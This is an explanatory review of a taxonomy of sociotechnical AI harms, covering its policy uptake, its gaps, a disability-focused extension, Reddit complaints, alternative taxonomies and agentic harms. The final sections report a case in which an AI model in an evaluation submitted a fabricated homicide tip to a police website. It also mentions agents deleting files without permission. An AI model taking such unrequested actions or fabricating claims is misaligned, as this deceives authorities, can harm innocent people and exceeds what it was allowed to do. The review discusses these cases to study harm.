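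Kiden and colleagues did measure agreement, but on ratings of images. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Averaged across the ratings, it ranged from 0.53 in the Pakistani group to −0.06 in the Nigerian group, where two men saw nothing demeaning in an image that the only woman found demeaning. People of the same nationality can evidently disagree about whether a picture demeans them even when the question is clear, and a coding manual wouldn't settle that disagreement.

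### Policy documents

The taxonomy's documented uses are mainly in research, and evidence that governments have adopted it is much weaker. A policy document can cite the taxonomy without using its categories, or use similar language without drawing on it.

Documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrate the difficulty. NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organizations, in January 2023 and completed the accompanying Playbook of suggested actions that March. The taxonomy's conference version appeared in August 2023, although a preprint had been available since October 2022.

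Some of the Playbook's language is close to the taxonomy's. In *Map*, the part about understanding a system's context and risks, NIST attributes socio-technical risks to the "interplay" between technical decisions and how people use a system, and asks organizations to consider effects on individuals, communities, society and the planet. But the Playbook's reading list on identifying harms contains three other works: Suresh and Guttag's framework, a 2020 paper that Kate Crawford co-wrote, and guidance from Microsoft. Crawford and researchers at Microsoft helped establish the vocabulary that the taxonomy later adopted, so the resemblance more likely comes from shared sources than from the taxonomy. NIST is now revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

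NIST published its Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework, in July 2024, after the taxonomy was published, so it could have cited the taxonomy. But NIST built the Profile around risks "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI, so a citation would not mean that NIST had adopted the five categories.

In Europe, the taxonomy's link to policy comes from researchers. Tantalaki and colleagues propose that organizations use the study's results in the risk and impact assessments that the EU's AI Act requires. Rismani and colleagues also cite the Act as a reason to improve measurement. Both teams offer the categories to people who must comply with the Act, but this doesn't show that regulators use them.

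Google employed most of the taxonomy's authors and helped pay for the study of 791 measures. It is therefore a likely place for the categories to be in use, but these ties don't show that its product teams use them to assess their systems.

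## Which harms does the taxonomy miss?

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the sources they reviewed. The sources were mostly academic and in English, and Western perspectives dominate them. They don't reflect advocacy by the communities that algorithmic systems affect, whose members may describe harms differently from researchers. The team finished extracting information in July 2022, so the taxonomy also misses later ideas about harm.

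It is hard to tell how much the Western outlook matters. Kiden and colleagues classified complaints from participants from 19 countries under the existing categories, but a team that starts with these categories may not notice what falls outside them. Shelby and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because a product team without a list depends on whatever its members happen to think of, but a list may lead the team to stop thinking once it has worked through all 20 sub-types. They ask users of the taxonomy to keep looking for harms that aren't on it.

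Shelby and colleagues also warn against using the taxonomy alone to quantify how much harm a system does. The taxonomy doesn't rank harms by severity or likelihood, so a phone that calls the wrong person and a loan app that drives a borrower to attempt suicide would each count as one interpersonal harm. A system that causes ten kinds of harm could therefore do less damage than one that causes a single kind. They add that some drawbacks of technology aren't harms, such as the inconvenience that can follow when people exercise their right to have data deleted.

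### A test against research on disability

*Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) is the most direct test of the taxonomy's coverage. The team searched computing publications from 2019 to 2023, along with a few other journals and reports from two nonprofits. They screened 423 publications and kept 76. The first author looked for passages in which disabled participants or researchers described how an algorithmic system affected disabled people's well-being, and tagged each passage with the taxonomy's sub-types. On a second pass, passages with several tags were either assigned a single central harm or split into separate harms. This produced 175 instances of harm, which the team grouped into 48 patterns.

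Every original sub-type except environmental harm appeared in the 76 papers. This supports the taxonomy, but the test was fairly easy to pass. People who tag passages from a list tend to find what is on it, and Wang and colleagues deliberately didn't seek agreement on the tags. Also, 72 of the papers came from venues run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose index was the starting point for the taxonomy's own corpus. The lack of environmental examples probably reflects the search, which covered venues that focus on users' experiences and rarely publish papers about the climate. Wang and colleagues expect the climate harms of AI to fall disproportionately on disabled people.

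Wang and colleagues merged two of the taxonomy's sub-categories, increased labor and service or benefit loss, because for disabled people they differ mainly in severity, depending on whether extra effort is enough to make a product usable. They then added three new ones. The published review has 22 sub-categories, but a draft (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2024) lists 24.

One addition covers people who can't verify a system's output. A blind person who uses software to describe their surroundings can't check the description by sight. If the software mistakes a stranger for a friend, the user might hug the stranger. Tools that explain a model's output often don't help, because many of them highlight part of an image. The original sub-type of service loss covers software that makes more mistakes for some people, but blind users would face more risk even if the error rate were the same for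 everyone. Wang and colleagues seem to have found this harm hard to place, since they call it a quality-of-service harm in their introduction but list it under interpersonal harm in their results.

Another addition is the rushed or forced adoption of assistive technology. An organization might replace human interpreters with cheap automatic sign language translation, which could satisfy the minimum legal requirements but leave Deaf people worse off. An evaluator who tested only the software would record its poor performance but miss that Deaf people had lost a better service.

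The last addition concerns the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a defect to be fixed in the person. Critics point out that disability also depends on whether a person's surroundings support them. Diagnostic software can reinforce the medical model even when its diagnoses are correct. The case for a new sub-category is weaker here because the taxonomy's cultural harms already include the spread of harmful beliefs, and Wang and colleagues also use the medical model as an example of alienation.

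### What people complain about

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent check, because its list of harms was built from social media posts without starting from an existing taxonomy. The researchers, most of them at Google, used one of the company's Gemini models to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model flagged about 575,000 posts as describing AI harms, extracted their main ideas, merged similar ones, and arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions.

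User frustration was the most common category, with 45% of posts. Fabricated or inaccurate answers accounted for 16%, and psychological distress for 14%. A post could belong to several categories, and frustration often accompanied another complaint. These shares are rough, because when the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 70% of the posts the model had flagged were about AI harm.

Rowe and colleagues didn't compare their list with the five categories, so the placements in this table are an interpretation based on the taxonomy's definitions.

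| Complaint on Reddit | Closest sub-type | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Technology-facilitated violence | Well |
| Leaked chats; personal data used to train models | Privacy violation | Well |
| Wrongful account bans with no appeal | Loss of agency or control | Well |
| Grief after a company retires a chatbot | Diminished health and well-being | Fairly well, though the harm comes from withdrawing a product |
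| Fabricated answers | Information harms | Partly: covers damage to shared knowledge, but not one user's loss |
| AI agents that delete files without permission | Loss of agency or control | Partly: covers the loss of control, but not the lost files |
| Outages and crashes | None | Poorly, unless they mostly affect a particular group |

Some harms fit the taxonomy poorly, mainly because allocative and quality-of-service harms both depend on group identity. Suppose a chatbot invents a tax rule and a user who follows it has to pay a penalty. If this could happen to any user, neither category applies. Misinformation counts as an information harm, but that sub-type is about the state of a society's knowledge, so the taxonomy has no obvious place for the user's penalty.

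Leaving out outages seems reasonable. Rowe and colleagues regard many of the frustration posts as routine complaints that companies can address with ordinary product improvements. Omitting fabricated answers is more serious, because people may act on them without realizing they are false. A team that relied on the taxonomy could overlook fabricated answers if they affected all users equally.

About 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, were grief complaints from people who had lost an AI companion. These posts spiked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The taxonomy can classify this distress, but Shelby and colleagues define harms as experiences that result from a system's deployment and operation, so a team using the taxonomy to prepare for a launch probably wouldn't think about what happens when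 the product ends.

Reddit is much less useful for finding gaps in the societal category. Its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and over 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. Few people can trace environmental damage or a concentration of power to a particular AI product, so the posts seldom mentioned either.

### Stricter categories and longer lists

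A more ambitious taxonomy could help people compare harms as well as think of them. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes HARM66+, which has 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Six cover harms to people, and five cover harms to wider systems such as the economy, infrastructure and the natural environment. Khan and Prithula intend each harm to fit only one category, which would make harms easier to count.

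HARM66+ also considers how long a harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. It ranks environmental harm as the hardest to reverse and financial or occupational harm as the easiest, since compensation or a new job can often repair the damage. An evaluator could therefore give the extinction of a species more weight than a month's lost wages. Many HARM66+ types also apply regardless of group identity. The tax penalty would fit under "loss of money and assets", and a company whose AI agent deleted its files could record a "loss of business data".

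The categories seem to overlap in practice. Khan and Prithula tested each category by asking whether removing it would make some morally important harms impossible to express. All 11 passed, which shows that each category contains something the others lack, but two categories can both pass and still overlap. Fraud, for example, appears under harms to the economy and harms to people, and political oppression appears under harms to society and harms to people. In one of Khan and Prithula's examples, students who lose control over their education to automated decisions suffer harms from three categories.

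Shelby and colleagues designed their taxonomy for practitioners who know very little about harms, so they kept the number of main categories manageable. Five categories are easier to remember than 66 types, and overlap between categories matters little in a planning meeting. A regulator comparing thousands of incidents has a greater need for strict categories and a measure of severity. HARM66+ is a better starting point for that job, even if its categories need more work.

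Other lists are broader because they cover things that might go wrong as well as harms that people have experienced. The MIT AI Risk Repository has 24 subdomains, and its scope includes AI systems that pursue unintended goals or escape human control. Rowe and colleagues found that their Reddit list fully covered 13 of these subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three, including the centralization of power and the welfare of AI systems. Experts can consider such dangers before anyone has experienced them.

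The Shelby taxonomy includes some anticipated harms, so its focus on harm doesn't fully explain why it omits uncontrolled AI. The search terms were probably a bigger reason. They included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", which lead mainly to research on fairness, and researchers who worry about losing control of AI rarely use either phrase.

Losing control of an AI system is a cause of harm, and the taxonomy already covers the effects, such as injuries, loss of autonomy and damage to political institutions. But its labels don't indicate scale. Human extinction would presumably count as an extreme case of diminished health and well-being. Leaving out such risks probably makes the taxonomy more useful to a team building résumé-screening software, because few of them apply, but it is a serious omission for a company developing the most capable AI models.

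### Harms from AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or filling in forms. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and identify four characteristics that increase it:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
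- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if it had a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions build on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

A search engine has little agency in this sense, because the user chooses what to search for and what to read. A system that takes a topic and writes a literature review has more. Chan and colleagues argue that such systems can cause harm without malfunctioning, because developers don't fully control how they behave, but that people are still responsible for that harm. The harms they expect include delayed effects across whole systems, weaker collective decision-making and extreme concentrations of power. Most of these would fit under the taxonomy's political and civic or macro socio-economic harms.

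A case from July 2026 shows where the taxonomy is less helpful. The AI company Anthropic had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to remember seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description of the killer.

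The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned about it only in October, when Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact".

The taxonomy can be used to classify the effects of a false tip, although the classification here is an interpretation that doesn't come from Anthropic or Shelby and colleagues. The tip was misinformation, which is an information harm. Shelby and colleagues count misleading information as misinformation whether or not anyone meant to deceive, so an evaluator wouldn't have to decide whether a model can have intentions. If detectives had followed up the tip, they might have wasted time or suspected an innocent person, which would be a political and civic harm. The victim's family might have suffered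 distress, a form of diminished health and well-being. The spam label prevented these further harms, so the incident was mostly a hazard.

The general causes in the taxonomy's category definitions don't include the cause of this harm, a system taking a harmful action that nobody asked for. The taxonomy would classify the harm the same way if a prankster had typed the same words into the form, but the remedies would be very different. The threat of prosecution might stop a prankster. In this case, Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Bot Mutiny reports, and is changing how it trains its models, according to Fortune.

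The four characteristics of agency explain the incident better. The task was highly underspecified, because the model had to decide what to do on each page. Anthropic had told it not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. The impact was also direct, since the model sent the form to a real police website, apparently without anyone approving it first.

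Because the taxonomy describes effects and leaves out causes, it can still classify an incident involving a kind of system that hardly anyone used in 2022. But a team trying to anticipate harm also needs to ask what its agent might do without being told to, and the 20 sub-types don't prompt that question. The team could use the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues to look for such actions, then use the taxonomy to work out whom those actions might hurt.
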